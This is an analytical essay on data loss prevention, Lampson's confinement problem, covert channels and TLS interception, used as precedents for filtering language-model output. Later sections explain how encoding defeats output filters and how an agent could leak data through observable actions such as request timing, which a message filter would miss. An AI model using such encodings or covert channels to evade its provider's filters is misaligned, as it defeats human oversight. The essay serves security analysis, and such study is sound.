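# Data Loss Prevention and Covert Channels as Precedents for Filtering AI Output

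## What do data loss prevention and language-model output filters have in common?

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data in files, on devices and in network traffic, and log or block attempts to send it out. Companies buy them to keep customer records, contracts and unpublished accounts away from people who should not have them. An output filter is a much newer tool, separate from the language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), that checks the model's answer and can block or replace it before it reaches the user.

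Data loss prevention (DLP) and language-model output filters both place an inspector between a sender and a receiver, with the power to stop the message. Suppose an employee of an insurance firm attaches a spreadsheet of 4,000 customers to an email and addresses it to her private account. She is the sender, the spreadsheet is the message, her private mailbox is the receiver, and DLP software on the firm's mail server is the inspector. Now suppose a stranger asks a chatbot for something dangerous, and the chatbot writes an answer. The language model is the sender, the answer is the message, the stranger is the receiver, and the inspector is an output filter that the chatbot's provider runs on its own servers. In both cases the organisation on the sending side owns the inspector, and it has no control over the message once the receiver has it.

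Besides blocking data, DLP systems may log the event, warn the user or an administrator, or quarantine the data, as Herrera Montano, García Aranda and colleagues describe in their 2022 survey. The decision can depend as much on the sender as on the content. For example, a firm may stop ordinary staff from sending out patent documents but allow its lawyers to do so.

### Where a company puts its inspectors

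The insurance firm's spreadsheet passes through several places on its way out, and no single program monitors all of them. In *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention*, a 2011 presentation from the security company Symantec, Hart, Manadhata and Johnson sort data into the three states that the industry commonly uses. Data at rest sits on file servers, mail servers and document systems. Data in motion is leaving the network in an email, an instant message or a web upload. Data in use is open on somebody's computer, where that person can print it or copy it to a thumb drive.

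A scanner for data at rest needs permission to open the company's storage, but it doesn't have to work in real time. It usually looks for confidential files that have been left unprotected and reports them. A tool for data in motion has to sit on the network path, parse whatever protocol the traffic uses, and decide what to do with each message while it waits. A tool for data in use has to run on the employee's own machine and detect when a program tries to print, copy or take a screenshot. Even a very good network inspector will miss a printed page, because the page never crosses the mail server.

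*Data Leakage Prevention* (Hauer, 2014) compares products that follow these lines closely. The security firm RSA sold one component for data centres, another for the network and a third for endpoints (the users' own devices). Its rival McAfee had four components. The components also had different limits. RSA's network tool handled only common protocols, such as those for web pages and mail, and Symantec's endpoint software ran only on Windows. These products date from 2013 and the details are outdated, but the reason for dividing the work still holds. Each tool can inspect only the data that passes the point where it is installed.

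Restricting access to the spreadsheet works reasonably well while the data is at rest. But the employee in the example is entitled to open the file because she needs it for her job, and Raman, Kayacık and Somayaji point out in *Understanding Data Leak Prevention* that access rules are hard to enforce once somebody has taken data out of its repository. After that, the inspector has to recognise sensitive content as it passes.

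### How DLP software recognises sensitive data

DLP products mainly use four methods to do this. Microsoft, whose Purview suite is a widely sold DLP product, describes all four as steps in a guide to reducing false positives, which are legitimate items that a filter wrongly flags. The methods differ mostly in how much the company using them has to supply before scanning starts.

A data loss prevention (DLP) rule looks for payment card numbers by their pattern, a run of 14 to 19 digits. Many order numbers and tracking codes fit the same pattern, so the rule also applies the Luhn check, an arithmetic test on the digits. Card issuers choose the last digit of each number so that the whole number passes.

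The checksum doubles every other digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In the invented number 9000 1234 5678 9016, the digits to double, read from the right, are 1, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 9. They become 2, 9, 5, 1, 6, 2, 0 and 9, which add up to 34. The remaining digits are 6, 0, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0, which add up to 26. The total is 60, so the number passes. If the 4 is mistyped as a 5, the total is 61 and the number fails.

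Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised the check in the 1950s to catch typing mistakes, not as a security measure. It rejects nine in ten random strings of digits. The rest pass, and so does the serial number of every mobile phone, because phone makers use the same check digit. DLP rules therefore look at the surrounding words as well. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number* assigns high confidence when a number passes and an expiry date or a phrase such as "security code" appears within 300 characters, and low confidence when the number stands alone.

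A company doesn't need to supply anything of its own to detect card numbers, because their format is public and the rule comes with the product. But such a generic rule cannot distinguish a customer's card number from an employee's own card number in a message to a hotel.

**Exact matching.** To tell those two apart, the software has to check against the customer list. Firms don't want to give that list to a scanning service, so they upload hashes of it instead. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters, always the same string for the same input, and nobody can practically run it backwards. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes the procedure. The company prepares a table of up to 100 million rows, with columns such as social security number, name and date of birth, and picks one column as the primary field. It hashes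 the values together with a salt, a random value mixed into every calculation, and uploads only the hashes. Without the salt, anyone who stole the table could hash all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and compare the results.

To check an email, the software first uses a pattern to find strings shaped like social security numbers. It hashes each string and looks for the result in the table. If it finds a match, it checks the nearby text for values from the table's other columns, called supporting fields, and each one it finds raises its confidence in the match. The primary field must have a regular format so that the first step can find it, which rules out using a surname.

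This method produces few false alarms, since a random nine-digit number will rarely belong to a customer named in the same paragraph. But the company must already have every value it wants to protect in a structured table, and must keep that table current.

**Document fingerprints.** Much of what companies want to protect is prose, which isn't organized in columns. Fingerprinting hashes many small pieces of a document and looks for those hashes in outgoing traffic. Hashing the whole file would be simpler, but any change to the document gives a completely different hash.

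Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, describe the classic version of fingerprinting in four steps. The software splits the document into words and cleans them up, for example by dropping very common ones. It cuts the sequence into overlapping fragments of a fixed length, then hashes each fragment. Finally, to keep the database small, it usually discards most of the hashes, using a fixed rule that keeps the same hashes wherever the same passage appears. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003), a paper on finding small partial copies within large sets of documents, presents a well-known rule of this kind.

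The sentence "the merger with Harlow closes on Friday" contains five overlapping three-word fragments: "the merger with", "merger with Harlow", "with Harlow closes", "Harlow closes on" and "closes on Friday". For simplicity, this example keeps every word. If an employee pastes the sentence into a long email about something else, the hashes of all five fragments still match. The software counts how many hashes the email shares with each protected document and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a set threshold. Changing "Friday" to "Monday" removes one match, while changing "Harlow" removes three because three fragments contain it.

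To make this method more resistant to rewording, Shapira and colleagues let fragments skip over words, and their software sorts the words in each fragment alphabetically. Some fragments therefore still match after a change in word order or a swapped synonym. This takes more space. By their formula, three-word fragments with up to two skips produce roughly six fragments per word of text, compared with one in the plain version.

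Fingerprints can also cause false alarms, which the same paper illustrates with two emails from one man. The first is about the schedule of a confidential pilot project, and the second invites a friend to play poker. Both end with the same signature block, so a fingerprint of the first email partly matches the second. Shapira and colleagues propose dropping any fragment that also appears in enough of the company's non-confidential documents.

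Microsoft lets the customer choose how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%, or require an exact match. A strict setting produces few false positives but more false negatives, which are sensitive items that slip through, and a loose setting does the reverse. In Microsoft's version, the company typically uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and the software looks for filled-in copies. Whether the software matches against a document or a template, someone has to supply it beforehand.

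**Trained classifiers.** A new memo is in no table and has no fingerprint, so DLP vendors turned to machine learning to detect such texts. A classifier is a program that learns to sort texts into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier* calls for 50 to 500 documents that belong to the category and 150 to 1,500 that do not.

Examples of harmless text are harder to collect than they seem. Hart and colleagues trained classifiers on companies' confidential and public documents and found that 40% of the classifiers leaned towards labelling documents secret. The training set contained too few harmless texts with ordinary words such as "policy" and "procedure", so the classifiers treated those words as signs of secrecy. The researchers added 10,000 Wikipedia articles as harmless examples and a second classifier to catch the first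 one's mistakes. The resulting system missed 1.6% of secret documents and wrongly flagged 0.46% of the companies' public ones, though some of the test collections were tiny (one held 23 leaked documents). In one of their slides, the researchers reasonably ask whether an organisation can even describe what is not secret.

A filter's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags, needs to be considered alongside the volume of traffic. If a firm sends 100,000 legitimate messages a day, a filter with a rate of 0.46% would stop 460 of them.

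Shapira and colleagues rate machine learning as the only established method that properly handles previously unseen confidential text. They also rate it unsuitable for finding one secret paragraph in a long document, because it classifies the document as a whole and most of the text is harmless.

### The language model and its filter

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Given a prompt, which is a question or instruction from the user, it produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The answer does not exist until the model generates it, so the provider has no original to fingerprint. To stop harmful answers, providers mostly rely on semantic classifiers, which are models trained to classify text by its meaning.

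Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, runs a filter alongside the model. The filter passes both the prompt and the answer through a group of classification models. One check can stop a prompt before it reaches the model, and the other, the output filter proper, can stop an answer before it reaches the user. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers can set the two checks independently, with a severity level for each category of harmful content. They can also use blocklists, a form of exact matching that looks for particular words.

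An email is complete when the mail server inspects it, but a chatbot's answer usually appears on the screen while the model is still writing, because people dislike waiting. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two problems for a filter that needs the whole answer. If the service shows the text at once and withdraws it after the filter rejects it, the user has already seen it. If the service holds the text until the filter finishes, every user waits, including the great majority who asked something harmless.

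Services compromise between checking output and releasing it quickly. In Microsoft's default streaming mode, the system collects the answer in chunks and checks each one before releasing it. An asynchronous mode releases every token immediately and runs the filter behind it, so the text appears more smoothly, but users may see content before the filter flags it.

Checking a half-written answer also differs from checking a whole one. An answer that begins "The quickest way to kill a" may go on to mention a frozen computer program or a neighbour, and the filter has to decide whether to allow those words before the next ones are written. Checking partial answers can also take much more computing. A filter that rereads the answer from the beginning after every token processes about 500,000 tokens for a 1,000-token answer, while a single check at the end processes 1,000.

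*From Judgment to Interference* addresses both problems with a monitor trained on 29,000 prompts and responses with harmfulness marks on individual tokens. It runs in parallel with the model, counts the tokens it judges harmful, and cuts the answer off when the count reaches a threshold. StreamGuard, the filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations of the text are, and steps in before any violation has appeared. Its developers report that it misses fewer unsafe answers than a comparable filter trained to spot the point where an answer turns harmful. However, a filter that works this way will sometimes stop an answer because of words the model might never have written.

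### Messages an inspector cannot read

All of these methods, old and new, assume that the inspector can tell what a message contains. This assumption can fail in several ways.

Encoding means rewriting a message in another form, which anyone who knows that form can convert back. Examples include Morse code and URL encoding, the notation with percent signs used in web addresses. In one of Microsoft's sample conversations, a user asks the chatbot to talk only in URL encoding. An inspector who recognises an encoding can undo it and read the message.

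Encryption rewrites a message so that only the holder of a key can read it. Even an inspector who knows exactly which method the sender used sees only scrambled characters. Microsoft says its document fingerprinting does not detect password-protected files, and Raman and colleagues suggested in 2011 that DLP tools should sit on the user's device, where they can inspect data before it is encrypted.

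A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing or system load. For example, the insurance employee and a friend at a rival firm could agree that an email sent before noon means the takeover is going ahead, and one sent after noon means it is off. The email itself would discuss only the weather. According to Hauer, DLP products of 2013 often left such channels to the endpoint software or ignored them. That is understandable in this case, because a scanner could read every word of the email and find nothing about the takeover.

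## How have encoding and covert channels defeated inspection?

DLP products have failed against much simpler tricks than sending an email at an agreed hour. In 2015, Swiss researchers tested products from three major vendors, some of which had earned high marks in trade magazines. They installed each product on a workstation and set it to block anything that contained an email address or either of two invented keywords. They then tried twelve ways of sending test data to a web server, including pasted text, Word, Excel and PDF files, and compressed archives.

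All three products blocked files uploaded through an ordinary web form, except that one missed 7z archives, which are similar to zip files. The researchers then had the browser encode each file in Base64 before sending it. Base64 represents any data with 64 common characters, and mail programs routinely use it for attachments. It turns the name "Harlow" into "SGFybG93", so a rule that searches for "Harlow" doesn't match. Two of the three products let every encoded file through.

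The remaining product blocked most of the encoded files because it checked each file when the browser opened it, before any encoding could happen. But it didn't check the clipboard, so an employee could copy text from a document and paste it into a web page. It also monitored only the browser, so a separate program could read and send everything. The two products that had missed the encoded files did check the clipboard, and they caught pasted text even when the web page encoded it afterwards.

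The researchers concluded that all three products could prevent accidental leaks, but that none could stop a frustrated employee with a browser, let alone malware (malicious software) with full control of the machine. Such malware can switch off the DLP software or encode the data before the company's network equipment inspects it. One vendor still advertised protection against insiders or malware. The sample was small and the products are old, so this is weak evidence about current products. Cornelissen (2012), in *Covert Channel Data Leakage Protection*, had reached a similar view after comparing his own design with a leading Symantec product. He found that such products target employees who leak data by mistake or because they lack another way to get something done.

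### More decoders

Vendors can respond to an encoding by adding a decoder for it. The DLP products in the 2015 test could open common office formats and several kinds of archive. According to Hauer, the security company Websense sold a suite in 2013 that could read text inside pictures, and the company claimed it could also detect custom encryption. Websense also advertised a feature, "Drip DLP", which it said would catch data that leaves slowly through many small events.

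A scanner can decode only the formats its vendor anticipated. Encodings can also be stacked. A scanner with ten decoders that tries every sequence of up to three layers must produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 versions of each message, and with five layers it must produce 111,110. Real scanners try fewer, because most wrong decodings give obvious nonsense that can be dropped early. But someone can still leak data by adding one more layer than the scanner will undo.

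Archives cause the same trouble because a zip file can contain another zip file. A small archive can also unpack into a file large enough to tie up the scanner. Scanners therefore limit how many layers they open and how much data they unpack, and somebody has to decide how to handle files that exceed those limits.

An inspector who cannot read a message can still try to detect that it is encrypted, commonly by measuring how evenly the data uses the available characters. English text is uneven, because "e" is common and "z" is rare, while encrypted data looks like random noise. Compressed data also looks random, because compression removes repetition. *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) calls telling the two apart "notoriously difficult" and notes that some forensic tools label such data "compressed or encrypted". Network inspectors have a harder job, because they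 often see single packets instead of whole files. A rule against everything that looks random would block most photographs and most Word documents, since Word's current format is a zip archive.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Decoders don't help when a message contains nothing to decode. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this situation on large computers shared by many customers who ran each other's programs. For example, a company that runs its confidential accounts through a tax program written by another firm needs to be sure that the program cannot pass the accounts to that firm. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

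He pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a bad calculation. If the program gets the tax wrong, the customer has the wrong figures as evidence and can claim compensation, but the customer will usually see no sign that the program has leaked the accounts.

Lampson listed the ways he could think of for the program to get data out and sorted them into storage, legitimate and covert channels.

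A storage channel is a place where the program can write and its owner can later read. Files and messages between programs are the obvious cases, but he also found a less obvious one. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The tax program can therefore signal to its owner by opening or closing a file, without putting any data in it, because the owner's program can test whether the file is locked. Repeating this with a few files gives a steady stream of bits.

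A legitimate channel is one that the program needs for its proper work. Lampson's example is the bill, a copy of which must go to the program's owner so that the owner can get paid. The program can hide information in the amount, up to the channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can carry reliably. Capacity is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a message chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits.

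If the program can charge anything from $100.00 to $199.99, it can choose among 10,000 different bills and so leak about 13.3 bits, exactly enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. If the customer accepts only whole dollars, there are 100 possible bills and the leak is 6.6 bits. Five fixed prices reduce it to 2.3 bits, and a single price reduces it to zero. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating the leak would take more drastic measures.

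Lampson's example of a covert channel is system load. The tax program can alternate between heavy calculation and reading from the disk, which changes the speed of everything else on the machine. A second program with the same owner can detect these changes. Other customers' work adds noise, but this only slows the transmission. Lampson observed that a suitable code will get the information through as long as the load has some effect on speed, however small.

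Information theory can be used to calculate how much noise slows a covert channel. If the receiving program misreads each signal with probability p, the capacity is 1 − H(p) bits per signal, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A receiver that is wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than chance, leaves a capacity of about 0.007 bits per signal, so the sender needs roughly 140 signals for every bit. At ten signals a second, the channel could still leak a 256-bit encryption key in about an hour at the fastest.

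### Closing the channels, and what it costs

The simplest rule Lampson considered was total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system, whose behaviour others can observe.

Lampson's better rule was masking, which requires the customer, not the program, to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, he noted that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates what the job will cost and sends an order for that amount, and the vendor can refuse. For covert channels, the customer would specify how much load the program may put on the machine at each moment. The operating system would then have to make the program match that load by slowing it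 down or adding unnecessary disk reads.

Closing covert channels can waste a lot of computing, so Lampson suggested that customers who can tolerate a small leak leave the channels open and limit their capacity. The limit helps only with channels that somebody has found, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, though he thought his six examples covered the range of possibilities.

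Two years later, Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* proposed a way to prove that an operating system closes the storage channels. Channels that rely on timing were harder to close, because almost any program can roughly tell how long things take and can make them take longer. In a passage reproduced in Hook's course slides, *Confinement* (2007), Lipner wrote that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", while the other channels could be closed with little effect on performance.

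Closing a covert channel can waste computing capacity, as Multics shows. Multics was an influential shared operating system that could hold data at several levels of military classification. Its rules stopped a program that had read secret data from writing to an unclassified file. But secret and unclassified programs shared one processor, so an unclassified program could tell how busy the secret ones were. According to Multicians, a website about the system, the scheduler could close this channel only by reserving time for the secret programs and leaving the processor idle when they didn't need it, even though the purpose of a shared computer is to let other programs use that idle time. The site also describes a channel through the system's memory management that was about as fast as electronic mail for short messages.

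Lipner cited the "high water mark" rule, which gives every new file the classification of the most secret material its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that this rule can create a new channel while closing others. Under the rule, a file's classification depends on what a program has read, so the label itself can carry information.

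### How fast is too fast?

The US Department of Defense put numbers on Lampson's alternative of limiting a covert channel's capacity. Its 1985 Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which it used to rate the security of operating systems, included a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The Department defined covert channels more broadly than Lampson did, to include hidden storage channels.

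The guideline treats more than 100 bits per second as a high rate because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device displayed it. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because some slow channels are so deep in a system's design that removing them would cost too much. It also asks for the ability to audit channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can at least find out about significant leaks afterwards.

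The table applies these rates to data of different sizes. A 16-digit payment card number counts as about 50 bits, because the Luhn check determines the last digit from the other 15. One megabyte is 8 million bits.

| Data | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card number (50 bits) | half a second | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 43 minutes |
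| One-megabyte file | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |

A limit of 1 bit per second protects a large file fairly well, since a spy would need three months of uninterrupted signalling to leak it. The same limit gives almost no protection to an encryption key, which may be what protects the file.

Gligor (1993) makes this objection to the 1985 figures in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, an official guide from the US National Computer Security Center. He argues that acceptable limits depend on what the computer holds. In the first of his two examples, a system stores 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the guideline calls high. Yet a spy could extract only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and long use of the channel would probably show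 up in the audit records. Gligor considers the threat negligible.

In the other example, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. Under the guideline, a channel of 0.1 bits per second could be left alone, but it would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, a key takes nearly nine hours to leak, and by then it has expired. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it means nobody can certify a computer as safe without knowing what its owner will store on it.

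Gligor's guide describes what designers can do about a known channel. They can remove some channels by stopping two programs from sharing a resource, though part of that resource then goes unused. Others can be slowed by adding noise. Many systems number new programs in sequence, so one program can tell from a gap in the numbers whether another has started something. This creates a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes its capacity negligible and adds almost no overhead. A technique called "fuzzy time" makes every clock that a program can read less precise, and it slowed one test system by only 5–6%. So Lipner's penalty wasn't always unreasonable for those who would accept slowing a leak instead of stopping it.

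Gligor notes that an auditor generally can't recover what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. The auditor often can't tell a leak from ordinary activity either, because both use the same system functions.

The military kept working on covert channels for particular connections. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, by Kang and Moskowitz of the Naval Research Laboratory, considers an unclassified system that sends messages up to a secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements to know that its messages have arrived, but the secret system can signal by delaying them. The pump is a device between the two systems that controls the timing of the acknowledgements, which limits the capacity of the channel without lengthening the average wait. The record is poorer for whole operating systems. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* recounts that attempts to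 block covert channels made development very expensive and produced systems that were hard to use and often slow.

### Wardens that rewrite the traffic

Computer networks offer covert channels too. Every packet of data carries a header with addresses and technical settings, and some of those settings don't affect delivery. A sender can hide a message by varying these settings, or the gaps between packets, while the contents of the packets remain harmless. The Swiss researchers who tested DLP products in 2015 knew of no vendor that claimed its product could handle such channels in web traffic.

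Specialists use the term "warden" for an inspector that looks for hidden communication. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) distinguishes passive wardens, which only monitor traffic for signs of a hidden message, from active ones, which interfere with the traffic. An active warden can damage a hidden message without finding it, by changing every packet in ways that honest users won't notice.

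Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, worked out how far an active warden can go to remove steganography, the hiding of a message inside something innocent. Their central idea is minimal requisite fidelity, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as a degree of accuracy that users still accept but that destroys covert communication. For example, if a packet header has an unused field, the warden can set it to zero in every packet without any loss to users.

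This works well for headers because a published specification defines what each field means. The warden can therefore overwrite the details that don't matter, and Fisk and colleagues claim high assurance that it can completely eliminate certain channels. Pictures, sound and prose have no such specification, so the warden can only make changes too small for people to mind. A sender may be able to hide information in larger features, which the warden can't change without people objecting.

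The insurance employee's arrangement with her friend shows both cases. If the firm holds all outgoing mail and releases it once a day, the friend can learn nothing from when she sends an email, and most staff will complain but manage. If the two instead agree that a mention of rain means the takeover is going ahead and a mention of sunshine means it is off, the firm can destroy the signal only by changing what the email says about the weather. Likewise, rewriting a language model's answers can remove a signal carried by their meaning only by changing that meaning.

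The 2021 paper on dynamic wardens describes covert channels that adjust themselves automatically until they get past whatever filter is in place. Such a channel can work around a fixed set of rewriting rules, so the paper proposes wardens that change as well.

### Measuring a leak without reading it

The Domain Name System (DNS) has caused companies more practical trouble than odd header fields have. DNS translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. A company can block many kinds of traffic, but its computers can hardly work without DNS lookups. Each lookup eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the name being looked up can carry a message to that owner.

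*A Survey on DNS Encryption* (2022) describes malware that breaks stolen data into small pieces and places them in a series of DNS lookups. In measurements, DNS tunnels have reached 110 kilobytes per second, or 880,000 bits per second, which is large by the standards of 1985, although tunneling generated up to 2,000% more traffic.

Detection of data hidden in DNS lookups has worked fairly well when the lookups are readable, because the names that carry data tend to look different from ordinary ones. Encrypted DNS hides those names from the network inspector. The same survey reports that in 2020 the hacking group Oilrig became the first known malicious actor to steal data through encrypted DNS.

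A detector that looks for strange names still relies on assumptions about what a leak looks like. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) avoids those assumptions by measuring how much information the lookups could carry. The method uses lossless compression, which shrinks data so that the original can be restored exactly. The compressed size is therefore an upper limit on the information in the data, whatever code the sender used. A thousand lookups of the same address shrink to almost nothing, while a thousand lookups of different random-looking names barely shrink. An analyst investigates any domain whose total exceeds a limit the company has chosen.

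Paxson and colleagues report that on company networks where they could see each computer's lookups, a limit of 4 kilobytes a day gave analysts one or two investigations a week on average. That is a light load for a method that doesn't need to recognise the leak. A lower limit would catch smaller leaks but produce more investigations.

Spread over a day, 4 kilobytes comes to about 0.37 bits per second, which falls between the 1985 guideline's threshold for auditing and its threshold for acceptable channels. At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take 250 days to leave unnoticed, but 125 encryption keys of 256 bits could leave every day. Gligor's objection applies here too, since the same limit can be strict for one kind of data and useless for another.

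### A model's answer is a legitimate channel

In Lampson's terms, the text that a chatbot sends to its user is a legitimate channel, like the bill, because it exists to carry information to that person. The designers of Multics had to search for timing effects, but the provider of a chatbot already knows where this channel is, and the output filter can read every character that passes through it.

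A covert channel in a language model's output can carry a lot of data. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most about 16.6 bits. Readable prose carries far less, because most words are partly predictable from the ones before. Even at one bit per token, though, a 1,000-token answer has room for almost four 256-bit keys, and a model that writes 50 tokens a second exceeds the acceptable rate of 1985, one bit per second, fifty times over. Someone who wants to get forbidden content past an output filter still has little need of a covert channel, because encoding the content in the answer itself is faster and easier, as it was for the files in Base64.

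Masking doesn't transfer well either, because the user would have to determine the answer before receiving it and so would have no reason to ask. A weaker version works for narrow tasks. If a model sorts insurance claims into "pay", "refuse" and "refer to a colleague", and the software around it rejects any other reply, the model can send at most 1.6 bits per claim, however cleverly somebody manipulates it. A general chatbot wouldn't be useful under that restriction.

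That leaves Lampson's less demanding alternative of limiting capacity. A provider can shorten answers or count what each query reveals, but the harm in an answer has little to do with its length. A single line that corrects a failed recipe for a poison may do more harm than a long essay on the history of chemistry. For a stolen file, by contrast, the number of bits leaked is a fair measure of the damage.

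Covert channels in Lampson's strict sense matter more for an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mail account. Even if its provider blocks it from sending a confidential file to anyone and checks every message it writes, the agent can still affect things that outsiders can observe, such as which web pages it requests and when. Like the tax program in Lampson's 1973 example, it could use these to leak information, and a filter that reads only its messages would miss the leak.

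## What did encrypted web traffic do to network inspection, and what did decrypting it cost?

Ordinary web encryption has hidden far more from network inspectors than covert channels, which are rare and have to be set up by someone. Most people using web encryption were not trying to evade anybody. Browsers fetch pages using the HTTP protocol. HTTPS is the same protocol inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts traffic between the browser and the website.

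*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS carried between 30% and 45% of the pages opened in Google's Chrome browser in 2015. By November 2016 it carried more than half of the pages opened on desktop computers (Google, 2016). The share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has barely moved since.

From July to September 2026, HTTPS carried 98.86% of web requests from people, 88.26% of requests from automated programs, and 95.10% of all requests, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The figures cover only requests on the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and those for September are provisional. In October 2026, Google changed Chrome's default settings so that the browser asks for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no such prompt in a given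 week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

If the insurance employee now uploads her spreadsheet of 4,000 customers through a webmail site, a DLP tool on the firm's network can record the server's IP address, the time, and roughly how much data she sent. It can usually also read the site's name, because the browser sends that name unencrypted in its first message, the Client Hello. It can't read the file's name or any of the rows, so it can't check them with card number patterns, hashes, fingerprints or classifiers, which all need readable text.

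The remaining information is a weak basis for a decision. The firm can block webmail altogether or flag large uploads, but at 100 characters a row the spreadsheet is only 400 kilobytes, smaller than most phone photos. If the firm uses the same webmail provider for its own mail, the tool may be unable to tell her private mailbox from her work account, since both can use the same site name.

### How a company decrypts the traffic

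TLS interception means decrypting web traffic at a middle point, inspecting it, and encrypting it again for the destination. TLS is meant to prevent this. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every computer holds a list of root certificates for the authorities it accepts, and the browser warns the user when a site's certificate doesn't trace back to one of them. No reputable authority would give an insurance firm a certificate in the name of a webmail provider.

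The firm can become an authority for its own computers, though, because it controls the lists on them. Interception then goes like this:

1. Administrators install the firm's own root certificate on every work computer. The matching private key, which signs new certificates, sits on an inspection appliance in the network. Engineers call this appliance a proxy or a middlebox.
2. The employee opens her webmail. Her connection reaches the proxy, which answers in place of the webmail server.
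3. The proxy opens a separate connection to the real server and receives the real certificate, which it ought to check.
4. The proxy makes a new certificate in the webmail provider's name and signs it with the firm's key. Her browser finds the firm's root certificate in the list and accepts the forgery.
5. She uploads the spreadsheet. The proxy decrypts it, the DLP software scans the readable text, and if nothing matches the proxy encrypts the file again and sends it to the webmail server.

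The employee sees no warning and could discover the interception only by checking who signed the certificate. Bursztein points out in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that this isn't a flaw in the browser, since whoever adds a root certificate already has control of the computer. Antivirus programs and some kinds of malware do the same thing on the user's own machine.

Interception removes only the layer of encryption that TLS added. If the employee puts the spreadsheet in a password-protected archive before uploading it, the proxy still can't read the file after decrypting the connection.

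### What interception did to security

The proxy replaces the browser's connection to the website with one of its own, so the employee is only as safe as the proxy's connection to the site. Suppose an attacker between the proxy and the webmail server presents a fake certificate. A browser would reject it, but a badly made proxy may accept it and then sign a certificate that the employee's browser trusts, so the browser cannot detect the fake.

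*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how common interception was. Interception is hard to count because proxies don't identify themselves. But a proxy sends its own Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and options it supports, and each browser has a characteristic list. For example, none of the four main browsers had ever supported an option called Heartbeat, so a connection labelled as Chrome that offers Heartbeat must come from another program. The method misses any proxy that copies the browser's list exactly.

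The researchers applied it to 7.75 billion handshakes, the opening exchanges of TLS connections, collected at the servers that Firefox browsers contact for updates, a group of popular shopping sites, and Cloudflare's network. They also graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with the security the user's browser would have had without interception. An attacker on the network path could intercept and decrypt a connection graded "severely broken".

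| Where | When | Connections intercepted | Of these, less secure | Of these, severely broken | Of these, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare (US only) | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

Two earlier surveys had put interception at 0.2% and 0.4% of connections, so these rates were at least ten times as high. The paper's introduction gives the shares of intercepted connections that became less secure as 97%, 32% and 54%, but its grade-by-grade breakdown adds up to the lower shares in the table, which are safer to quote. The Cloudflare rate is also an adjusted figure. The first count was 31%, which the researchers thought was inflated by automated programs posing as browsers. They reached 10.9% by dropping suspicious traffic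 and keeping only large US networks that mainly serve end users.

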